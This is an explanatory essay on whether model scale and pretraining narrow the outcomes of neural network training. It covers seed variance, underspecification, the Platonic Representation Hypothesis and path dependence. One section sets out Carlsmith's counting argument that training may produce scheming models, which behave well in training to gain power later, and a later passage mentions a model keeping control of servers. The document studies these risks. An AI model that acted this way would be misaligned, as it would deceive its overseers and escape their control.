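# Whether scale and pretraining shrink the set of solutions training can reach

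## What it means for training to leave the outcome open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. At each step, a program feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a number measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and a training run is one execution of it, from starting weights to finished model. The starting weights are usually small random numbers, and the examples arrive in a shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed start from different weights and process the data in a different order.

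Training examples specify what a network should output for certain inputs, but they rarely determine everything it will do on others. Training is underdetermined when its data and procedure leave some of the final model's behaviour open. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for the largest AI systems. Small networks that differ only in their random seed can end up behaving quite differently. Larger networks, or networks that start from the same weights, might end up more alike.

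Developers now build most language models in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection of writing, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the base model on something narrower, such as example conversations or human ratings of its answers. A network trained from scratch starts from random weights instead of a base model. Seeds determine the random choices in both stages. If a team fine-tunes one base model ten times with different seeds, only the random choices in fine-tuning vary. All ten runs start from the same base model and inherit whatever its single pretraining run determined.

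### Compatible, reachable and probable solutions

Suppose a network has to sort images into three classes, and every training image in class 1 is a red square, every one in class 2 a green ellipse and every one in class 3 a blue triangle. A network that responds only to colour gets every training label right, and so does a network that responds only to shape, so their training scores are identical. They disagree on a blue square, which the colour network puts in class 3 and the shape network puts in class 1. The blue square is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in training.

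Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a training set of computer-drawn images of simple objects in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested networks on images where these cues predicted different labels. With three classes, a network that uses colour alone scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3%, or chance level, when shape does.

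It helps to keep three things apart here.

The compatible solutions are all the functions a network could represent that fit the training data equally well. They include the colour rule, the shape rule, and many mixtures of the two, such as using shape for large objects and colour for small ones. The network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent, limits this set and grows with the network's width and depth. The set contains functions rather than lists of weights because many lists of weights compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list without changing any output.

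The reachable solutions are the compatible ones that a given training procedure has more than a negligible chance of producing. This set may be far smaller than the set of all compatible solutions, and it depends on the procedure as well as the data.

Then there are the probabilities themselves. Two solutions can both be reachable while one turns up in 99 runs out of 100.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three different kinds of network, ten times each with different initial weights, and every network learned to rely on colour, scoring near 100% on the colour test. In two of the three kinds, scores for the other cues were 33.3%, which is what a pure colour rule would give. The researchers also produced networks that used shape, by training on the full range of images with shape as the label. They then changed the weights of these shape networks at random and trained them again. The networks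 still used shape after small changes but shifted to colour after larger ones. Colour networks returned to colour even after large changes. The shape rule was therefore compatible with the training data, but training found it only when it started close to it, not when it started from random weights. This is a toy case, but it shows how a starting point can change which solutions are reachable while the set of compatible ones stays the same.

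Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever, apart from the data, makes a learning process favour one solution over another. To explain why networks favoured colour, Scimeca and colleagues point to a bias towards simplicity. They estimated how large a network has to be to memorise each cue, and got about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation, which closely matches the order in which networks learned the cues. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found the same ranking of colour over shape in other images, and noticed that networks favoured the cue that a linear readout could best extract before training. The two explanations are broadly compatible, and under either one, cues that fit the data equally well were not equally likely to be learned.

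An outcome that doesn't appear in ten training runs may still be reachable. One with a probability of one in four would be missing from ten independent runs about 6% of the time, and one with a probability of one in five hundred would nearly always be missing.

### How researchers measure the spread

The crudest measure is the spread of scores across seeds. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gave accuracies around 90.5% about as often as accuracies around 91.0%. The seed alone can therefore make two models differ by half a point. This gap may overstate the difference in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of seeds more than a full point apart on the same benchmark. But when the test images were divided in two, the best network on the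 first part was not above average on the second, so most of the gap was luck with a finite test set.

Averages can also hide large differences between seeds in a small share of cases. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models trained from three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration, with scores from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 and a mean of 0.061, and it was 0.160 or more in a tenth of the combinations. The few phenomena with wide gaps tended to be ones the models had learned poorly.

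Score spread misses a more basic difference between models, because two models can earn the same score by getting different questions right. If two models each answer 90% of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly, each makes 100 mistakes. They agree on every answer if they miss the same questions, and disagree on 200 questions, or 20%, if they share no mistakes. With x shared mistakes, they disagree on 200 − 2x questions. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 mistakes and disagree on about 18% of the questions.

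Real pairs of runs tend to fall in the middle. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) recounts an earlier finding by Nakkiran and Bansal that the rate at which two runs disagree nearly equals their error rate. It proves that the two rates should match on average when the runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that their combined confidence matches how often they are right. The two models above would then disagree 10% of the time and share half of each model's mistakes.

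Disagreement between models can reach the upper limit. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a data set of 100 points on which four simple classifiers each reach the best possible accuracy for their type, 75%, and any two of them disagree on 50 points. In records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and 44% of people had a prediction that depended on which near-best model was picked. Marx and colleagues found these models by a mathematical search for the greatest possible conflict, so their figures describe the compatible solutions. Rerunning an ordinary training procedure with new seeds samples the reachable solutions, which could disagree much less.

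Raw disagreement can mislead when comparing small models with large ones, because more accurate models have less room to disagree. Two models at 98% accuracy cannot differ on more than 4% of questions, however differently they work. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, describes a correction that places the observed disagreement between the least and the most that the two error rates allow. On that scale, a pair at 90% accuracy that disagrees on 10% of questions and a pair at 98% that disagrees on 2% both score 0.5, even though the second pair's raw disagreement is five times lower.

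Researchers can also compare the numerical outputs that determine a model's final answer. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) does this for classifiers, which distinguishes a near-tie from a confident answer.

These measures usually apply to inputs that resemble the training data. For safety, it often matters more how much runs differ on inputs unlike the training data, and they can differ widely there even when they perform equally well on ordinary inputs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 small agents to navigate mazes for a reward. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then gave them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents headed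 for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated competently.

At first sight this looks like the seed choosing between shape and colour. The better explanation seems to be that yellow on a screen is a mix of red and green light, and an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. When the researchers trained another 100 agents against a black background and offered them a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, though many showed no strong preference. So colour was still doing much of the work, as it did for Scimeca and colleagues, but which part of the colour signal the agent relied on came down to chance. Whether training "leaves the outcome open" can depend on how finely one describes the outcome. There were rarer cases as well. Out of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while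 remaining highly capable. (The seed in these experiments also changed which mazes the agent trained on, so not all of the spread comes from the initial weights.)

Other measures compare networks' internal representations, which are the activations that each layer produces for a given set of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues stress that similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations, so agreement on answers does not prove that networks share a mechanism. Researchers must also choose which differences between representations to ignore. Most measures ignore the order of the neurons, many ignore rotations, and some ignore any reversible linear transformation. Measures of this last kind can rate almost any two networks as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs. Hermann and Lampinen used a more discriminating method and found that networks trained on easy features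 had more consistent representations across runs than networks trained on hard ones.

The last measure compares the weights of two trained networks of the same design directly. If the networks have weights W₁ and W₂, the blends αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1, form a straight line between them. If loss stays low along the whole line, the networks have linear mode connectivity and sit in the same loss basin, a region of low loss that higher loss separates from other such regions. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends, and treat anything under 2% as no barrier. Recent work on combining models, such as *Model Merging* (2026), uses a loss barrier in much the same way.

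Frankle and colleagues used the barrier to find out when a run's outcome becomes fixed. They made two copies of an image network, trained them on differently ordered data, and measured the barrier along the line between the two trained networks. When they copied the network before any training, the barrier was so high for all but the smallest design that blends from the middle of the line did no better than guessing. The barrier vanished when they first trained the network for a small part of the run, 3% for one small network and 20% for a larger one on a harder data set. After that point, the order of the data no longer affected which basin the network ended up in.

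Two models can be connected by a path of low training loss and still classify a blue square differently. Scimeca and colleagues found curved paths of near-zero training loss from networks using one cue to networks using another, with a quick switch between cues somewhere along the way. Because these paths are curved, they do not contradict the usual reading of linear connectivity.

### Path dependence

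In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can alter how the final model behaves off-distribution, and what the network learns first shapes what it learns later. If it is low, different runs converge on similar behaviour. Early structures may differ between runs, but more powerful ones later replace them, and a researcher can predict the result without following each step.

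Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish consistency between runs, which is how well one finished model predicts another from a slightly different run, from consistency over time, which is how well a model halfway through training predicts the same model at the end. The two need not trade off. Runs could agree from beginning to end, or they could differ and also change abruptly late in training, in which case neither a second run nor an early check would help much in predicting the final model. A trade-off is also possible, where either runs differ and each stays on its early course, or runs agree because late training erases the early differences. The image networks of Frankle and colleagues look like the first of these, since copies diverge at the start and the basin is settled soon after. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether the two kinds of consistency trade off, and expect the answer to vary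 with the task and the network. Hubinger has also used the distinction in arguing about how likely training is to produce deceptive models.

### Why the size of the set matters

That last worry is called scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later, for goals the training did not intend. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a counting argument for expecting it. If a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in training, a non-scheming model that earns high reward needs a rather specific goal, such as wanting the coins, the reward itself or something closely tied to them. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal (paperclips, staples, universal happiness), because behaving well now could help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. On this argument, schemers far outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well in training, so, other things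 equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith is hesitant about this final step, which has stronger and weaker versions. The plain version predicts what training will produce from a count of compatible solutions, and the shape-and-colour networks show that the actual results can differ greatly from such a prediction. If scale and pretraining reduce the reachable solutions to a small group, the proportion of schemers among all compatible solutions is a poor guide to the likely result. The forecast then has to rest on which solutions are in that group and how often training reaches each one.

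## The view that scale and pretraining narrow the outcome

Some researchers expect that training can reach only a small set of solutions in the largest models. Their arguments are based on how well these models predict text, how they represent data internally, and how developers build them on top of a base model. Different researchers support different arguments, and some of the arguments concern only prediction and don't address what a model will do after fine-tuning.

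### Agreement forced by good prediction

A base model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, note that language models that perfectly fit the distribution behind their training text would all converge to the same distribution. No real model fits perfectly, but standard results in information theory imply that models close to that distribution are also close to each other.

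Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context, and q for a model's probabilities. The model's loss is the average of −log q over the tokens that actually occur, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Even a model that knew p exactly would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. A model's excess loss, e, is whatever it has beyond that minimum, and it equals the average over contexts of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

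KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. TV is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In any single context, TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p, q)/2). The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the average distance between a model and the truth is at most √(e/2). The distance between two models also can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth, which gives:

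average TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ √(e₁/2) + √(e₂/2)

If both models have an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token, each term is √0.01 = 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. At 0.08 nats each, the bound is 0.4. For example, two models are 0.2 apart in a context where one gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 70%, if every other token is at least as likely under the second model. The derivation doesn't depend on seeds, architectures or training methods, so even two models from rival companies would have to agree this closely if both predicted the same text this well.

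The bound is only an upper limit on how much two models can differ. Two bad models can agree perfectly by making the same mistakes, and Fehlauer and colleagues found a stretch of early training in which models trained from different seeds grew less alike while their losses kept falling. When each model has 0.5 nats of excess loss, the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. It also weakens over longer passages, because excess loss adds up from token to token. At 0.02 nats per token, a 25-token passage has 0.5 nats of excess loss, so the bound allows the two models' distributions over whole passages to be completely different. Nobody knows exactly how unpredictable human text is, so nobody can compute a real model's excess loss exactly, and the figures above are illustrations.

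For safety, the bigger problem is that the bound applies to an average over the training distribution. Suppose one context in 10,000 poses a kind of question that one model nearly always gets right, while another gives the right answer a probability of only 0.7%. The second model's loss is about 5 nats higher on each of these contexts, but this adds just 0.0005 nats to its average loss. Two models could therefore have almost the same average loss and still disagree almost completely in a rare situation. The bound does not apply to inputs that never occur in the training distribution.

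This argument also applies only to prediction. It covers pretraining, as well as fine-tuning on example conversations if p becomes the distribution of those conversations. It doesn't carry over to training on human ratings, because there the model is trained to earn a high score rather than to match a fixed distribution, and quite different answers can earn the same score.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

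Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' internal representations of the world are converging, even when the networks are trained with different objectives, on different data, and on different kinds of data such as images and text. Two networks represent data alike in this sense if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and the hypothesis is that networks that learn enough from either kind of data will recover the same statistical model of the underlying events.

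Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. One, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A network that does two tasks must use a representation adequate for both, and each further task can only shrink the set of adequate representations or leave it unchanged. Predicting text counts as a great many tasks at once, since the next token may depend on grammar, arithmetic or geography.

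How much the set of solutions shrinks depends on which tasks developers add. In the coloured-shapes example, a few labelled pictures of blue squares would eliminate either the colour rule or the shape rule, whereas another million red squares would eliminate neither. Internet-scale data surely distinguish many rules that fit small data sets equally well. But the argument doesn't guarantee that they distinguish a particular pair, such as two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

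Their capacity hypothesis is that larger networks are more likely to converge on the same representation. Suppose one representation is best for a given objective. Two small networks may be unable to express it and instead learn different approximations. Two larger networks can express more functions, so both are more likely to be able to express the best representation and to find it. This assumes that a single best representation exists and, when the networks have different objectives, that those objectives favour similar solutions.

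A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which on its face should make outcomes more varied. Huh and colleagues ask what would stop a billion-weight model from learning an overly complicated representation unlike anyone else's. Their answer is the simplicity bias hypothesis, on which deep networks favour simple fits to the data and bigger networks do so more strongly. Some of this preference comes from deliberate penalties, such as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Some of it seems to arise without any penalty. A strong enough bias could leave only a few solutions reachable even as the compatible ones multiply, so the capacity hypothesis leans heavily on this one. (Whether added width really has this effect is a question that theory and experiment can address directly, and a later section takes it up.)

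They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. The proof concerns networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the similarity that the best such network assigns to two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information, log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so a network trained on either will end up with the same similarities. Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture can fully convey a belief in free speech, and that networks with access to different information cannot converge completely.

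### What their measurements found

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and for each item they listed the ten nearest neighbours according to each model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists share. Since it isn't obvious which layers to compare, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families.

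Better language models aligned better with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear, even though the language models had not been trained on images. The scores were low, however. The highest was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so even the best-aligned pairs shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of large differences still to explain.

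They also compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 images of places. Models that did well on more of 19 standard visual tasks had representations more alike than those of weaker models. Most of the 78 were small networks that differed in their training data, some of it synthetic, so competence varied with the data as well as with scale, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

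### Disputes over the similarity scores

Much of the argument since then has been about how to measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score as more alike even when there is no real similarity. One cause is that larger models have wider layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among all pairs of inputs, gives unrelated representations a positive score that rises as layers get wider relative to the number of test items. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs tends to be higher by chance.

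Gröger and colleagues correct the scores by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer match their images, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search over layers. They count only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the measure Huh and colleagues mainly relied on, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near which, but not on the overall layout or the exact distances. They present this as a weaker version of the hypothesis that "refines rather than refutes" the original.

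In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question the neighbour overlap measure itself. In a pool of only 1,024 items, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger pool, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one naming the same make. When the researchers enlarged the pool to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a pool of a million, stronger language models no longer aligned better with vision models unless the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

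This is the strongest criticism of the claim about images and text, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that two language models end up alike. In the same enlarged pools, pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models detailed image captions and compared the models' rankings of distances between items within a category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. So models that learn from similar text seem to organise it in similar ways, including the fine details.

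Both criticisms have received replies. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since their local measure checked only which items are related, while their global ones also compared numerical distances or similarities. You, Jang and colleagues built a global measure that does not compare numerical distances. It links all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap rose with model size even after correction, whereas agreement on exact distances was much weaker.

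Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, accept less of this. About 88% of the tree links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. But they found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend by itself, because the chance level it subtracts may grow faster than the score. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of four model families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. They attribute at least part of the fall in larger pools to ten neighbours covering a much smaller region when there are more items. For language models that differed only in their seed, the overlap stayed almost flat as the pool grew from 256 to 16,384 items.

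Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing representations. Shi and colleagues also found that without this step, the upward trends in one family of language models turned downward, for neighbour overlap as well as for CKA. This result comes only from that family's middle layers, but a trend that depends on one choice of preprocessing is weak support for a general law.

Other critics question what alignment would mean even if the scores were sound. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) doubts that models and their capacity can fully explain alignment, because a representation also depends on the data researchers feed in for the comparison. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures do not show that networks represent reality, because the networks may have learned the same spurious correlation. This objection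 is serious for the "Platonic" part of the hypothesis, but it matters less for whether outcomes narrow, because networks that all learn the same spurious correlation have still converged.

Shi and colleagues offer some evidence about which of the three proposed causes makes runs agree. They studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It can stretch its internal representation and undo the stretch in its output layer, so runs with identical outputs can have different internal distances. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on those distances to within a strict tolerance, however much data they had. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples. In this toy case, then, extra data alone did not settle the representation, but adding weight decay did. Realistic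 networks may not need weight decay to agree. In image classifiers trained without it on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on nearest neighbours, which the researchers had not predicted.

None of this work measures goals. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about how networks represent data, and networks with similar representations could still have different goals, because an accurate model of the world is useful for pursuing almost any goal. For example, a model whose goal is to get gold coins would benefit from knowing where the coins are, and so would a schemer whose goal is to make paperclips but who collects coins to do well in training.

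### The argument from pretraining

The argument from pretraining bears more directly on behaviour. Developers usually fine-tune on far less data than they used in pretraining, and if they also take small steps, the weights may not move far. Call the base model's weights w, and suppose that two fine-tuning runs change them by δ₁ and δ₂. For small changes, the output on an input x is approximately

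f(x; w + δ) ≈ f(x; w) + ∇f(x; w)·δ

where ∇f(x; w) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. The term f(x; w) comes from the base model and is the same in both runs. The two fine-tuned models differ only by about ∇f(x; w)·(δ₁ − δ₂), which is small if the changes are small and the output isn't too sensitive to them. Unlike the bound from excess loss, this reasoning applies to inputs that appear in neither run's training data. If it holds, the base model has already settled most of what the result will do, and the seed used in fine-tuning has little left to decide.

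Huh and colleagues don't make this argument, but they note that developers are building more and more systems on a small number of pretrained models. Frankle and colleagues' results also fit the argument, since copies of an image network that split off after some shared training ended in the same loss basin. A later section covers more direct tests, which fine-tune one language model many times.

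The weak point in this argument is the step from weights to behaviour, because a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot. Fine-tuning can turn a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions and refuses some of them. Defenders of this view can reply that the base model was already capable of both kinds of behaviour, and that fine-tuning only makes one of them the default. That may be right, but if a small change in weights is enough to set the default, two slightly different changes might set different defaults. Fine-tuning can also undo some convergence. Huh and colleagues tested several CLIP models, vision models that had learned from images paired with text and aligned unusually well with language models. Their alignment fell after further training on image classification.

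Even at its strongest, the argument applies only to runs that share a base model. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that a trend towards fewer pretrained models does not imply that different pretrained models would learn the same representation. Close agreement among models fine-tuned from one base model is therefore not evidence of what a second pretraining run would have produced.

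## The view that they leave the outcome open or open it further

Other researchers doubt that scale and pretraining settle much of the behaviour that matters for safety. They can accept that large models make similar predictions on ordinary text, but they argue that good prediction only weakly constrains behaviour in rare cases, and that chance can still decide how a model does a new task when several methods work equally well. Some also suspect that size makes outcomes more varied, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways and may have more distinct solutions close to its starting weights. Later sections examine these claims about size, and the arguments below don't depend on them.

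### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning test examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. This is stricter than underdetermined training, because the models must perform similarly on new examples as well as on the training set.

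They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. Doctors often draw ink around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and one image classifier learned to rely heavily on the ink. The ink helps predict the label in such images, so every run that fits them well should learn to use it. When a pipeline is underspecified, by contrast, runs that differ only in their random seed can have different faults.

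A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Infected people pass on a disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5. Both fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 15% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

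To look for the same problem in neural networks, they retrained a network many times with different seeds and confirmed that the copies scored alike on held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't check. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

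The ResNet-50 copies were trained from scratch, so this result provides little evidence about pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from one set of pretrained weights, and the evidence from those runs is mixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, at 0.8 points, but larger on low-contrast images, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8. However, ResNet-50 averaged only 9% on the low-contrast images, so its copies could not differ much. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, pairs of the larger models disagreed on 25% of images, compared with 51% for pairs of ResNet-50 copies.

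The larger models were also more accurate, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Their disagreement was about 26% of the maximum their error rates allowed, compared with 51% for ResNet-50. So a bigger network and a shared pretrained start went with closer agreement, but plenty of variation remained. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecified behaviour may account for a larger share of the improvement still available on unfamiliar inputs.

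### Why a low loss leaves rare cases open

Two models can disagree sharply in a rare context with almost no effect on their average losses, as the example of one context in 10,000 showed, and the effect shrinks as the context gets rarer. Suppose two models differ by 10 nats on one context in a million in the training data. One gives the right token a probability about 22,000 times higher than the other does, but this changes the difference between their average losses by only 0.00001 nats. A model can also be this wrong in many rare contexts. With an average excess loss of 0.02 nats, it could have an excess of 10 nats in as many as one context in 500, if it had no excess loss on the rest.

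But a one-in-a-million context still turns up ten million times in a training set of ten trillion tokens, and each time training strongly pushes the weaker model to correct its mistake. A network with spare capacity can learn from these examples without getting worse at anything else, so more data and more capacity should reduce this kind of disagreement. The calculation therefore doesn't show that large models disagree. It applies most strongly to situations that appear a handful of times in training or not at all, such as a model having real control of a company's servers and a chance to keep it.

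D'Amour and colleagues found a related result when they pretrained a 340-million-weight version of BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds. They tested the models on StereoSet, in which a model scores options for a missing piece of text. One option is nonsense, one fits a social stereotype and one goes against it. The models varied more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how well they avoided nonsense, which is close to what pretraining had taught them. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. Stereotypes aren't rare in text, so this doesn't test the calculation directly, but it fits the idea that seeds matter more for behaviour that is further from the training task.

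### Kirk's argument about short pretraining

Robert Kirk's *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023) disputes the argument from pretraining, which is that fine-tuning a shared base model has little effect on the outcome. Kirk's objection concerns the largest language models of the time.

A pretrained model already computes many features that could be useful for a new task. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, and every dangerous request in their data is rudely worded. Refusing based on topic, tone or a mixture of the two would fit the examples. Kirk argues that after long enough pretraining, one set of features will probably stand out as the most predictive, and every fine-tuning run will use it. After shorter pretraining, several sets may be about equally useful, and which one a run uses can depend on the seed. He also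 explains this in terms of loss basins, arguing that longer pretraining takes a model deeper into a basin, so fine-tuning runs are more likely to stay there if the new task is reasonably compatible with the old one.

Kirk's evidence came mostly from small language models. His main example was that fine-tuned copies of BERT often end up in separate basins, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, do not. He reasoned that the largest models resembled BERT because developers trained them for a single pass over the data, which he took to be well short of convergence, the point at which further training brings almost no improvement. He therefore expected fine-tuning them to be path-dependent, with different runs using different mechanisms and generalising differently off-distribution.

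Kirk wrote the post in about two hours, labelled its main inference speculation and said that experiments could test it. He found one of the studies he relied on less convincing than the others because it trained only one pair of models per experiment. He also expected the result to depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, since large enough steps can push a model out of any basin. He thought that Chinchilla and LLaMA, which had more training data for their size, might fine-tune more consistently than GPT-3 and PaLM.

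That last prediction matters more now because many developers use much more data per weight than they once did. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per weight. Chinchilla trained on about 20 per weight. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, though the 405-billion-weight version had about 38. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish these figures. If data per weight is a fair guide to convergence, Kirk's premise no longer fits many small models, and it fits large ones less well than it fit GPT-3.

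The number of passes is only a rough guide to convergence, however. A single pass can be very long if it covers trillions of tokens, and many passes don't guarantee convergence. BERT, Kirk's example of an unconverged model, went through its training text about 40 times. Convergence on text prediction also doesn't ensure that one feature stands out for a fine-tuning task. In the refusal example, topic and tone predict the label equally well however long pretraining lasted, so the result would depend on which is easier to use in fine-tuning. Kirk's premise about convergence now fits many models poorly, but a task may still have several equally useful features.

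### Feedback in reinforcement learning

Pretraining and fine-tuning on example conversations use data that don't depend on what the model does. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's early tendencies therefore affect the data it learns from later. In a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Kirk points out that different seeds often give quite different results in reinforcement learning research.

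Some of the lasting influence of early training comes instead from a loss of the ability to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that trained too heavily on their first experiences and learned badly from then on. These agents later collected data that were good enough to learn from, but they could no longer use them. According to a survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later researchers have attributed the problem less to early overfitting and more to measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding.

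Researchers have worked out the feedback argument most precisely for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, consider a model that has several correct ways to solve a problem. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so a model that always uses one of them scores as well as a model that uses them all equally. But the model learns only from the attempts it actually makes. Suppose it makes K attempts in each round and uses two correct solutions with probabilities π₁ and π₂. In their analysis, the expected change in the log of the ratio between them is

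E[Δ log(π₁/π₂)] = ηAK(π₁ − π₂)

where η sets the size of the training step and A is the credit that each correct attempt receives. If π₁ is larger, the ratio tends to grow, which widens the gap and makes the next expected change larger still. A solution that falls far enough behind may stop appearing. With 16 attempts per round, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of rounds, and one with a probability of 0.1% in fewer than 2%. When Lochab and colleagues started a small simulated model with all correct solutions equally likely, training still collapsed onto one of them, and which one was arbitrary.

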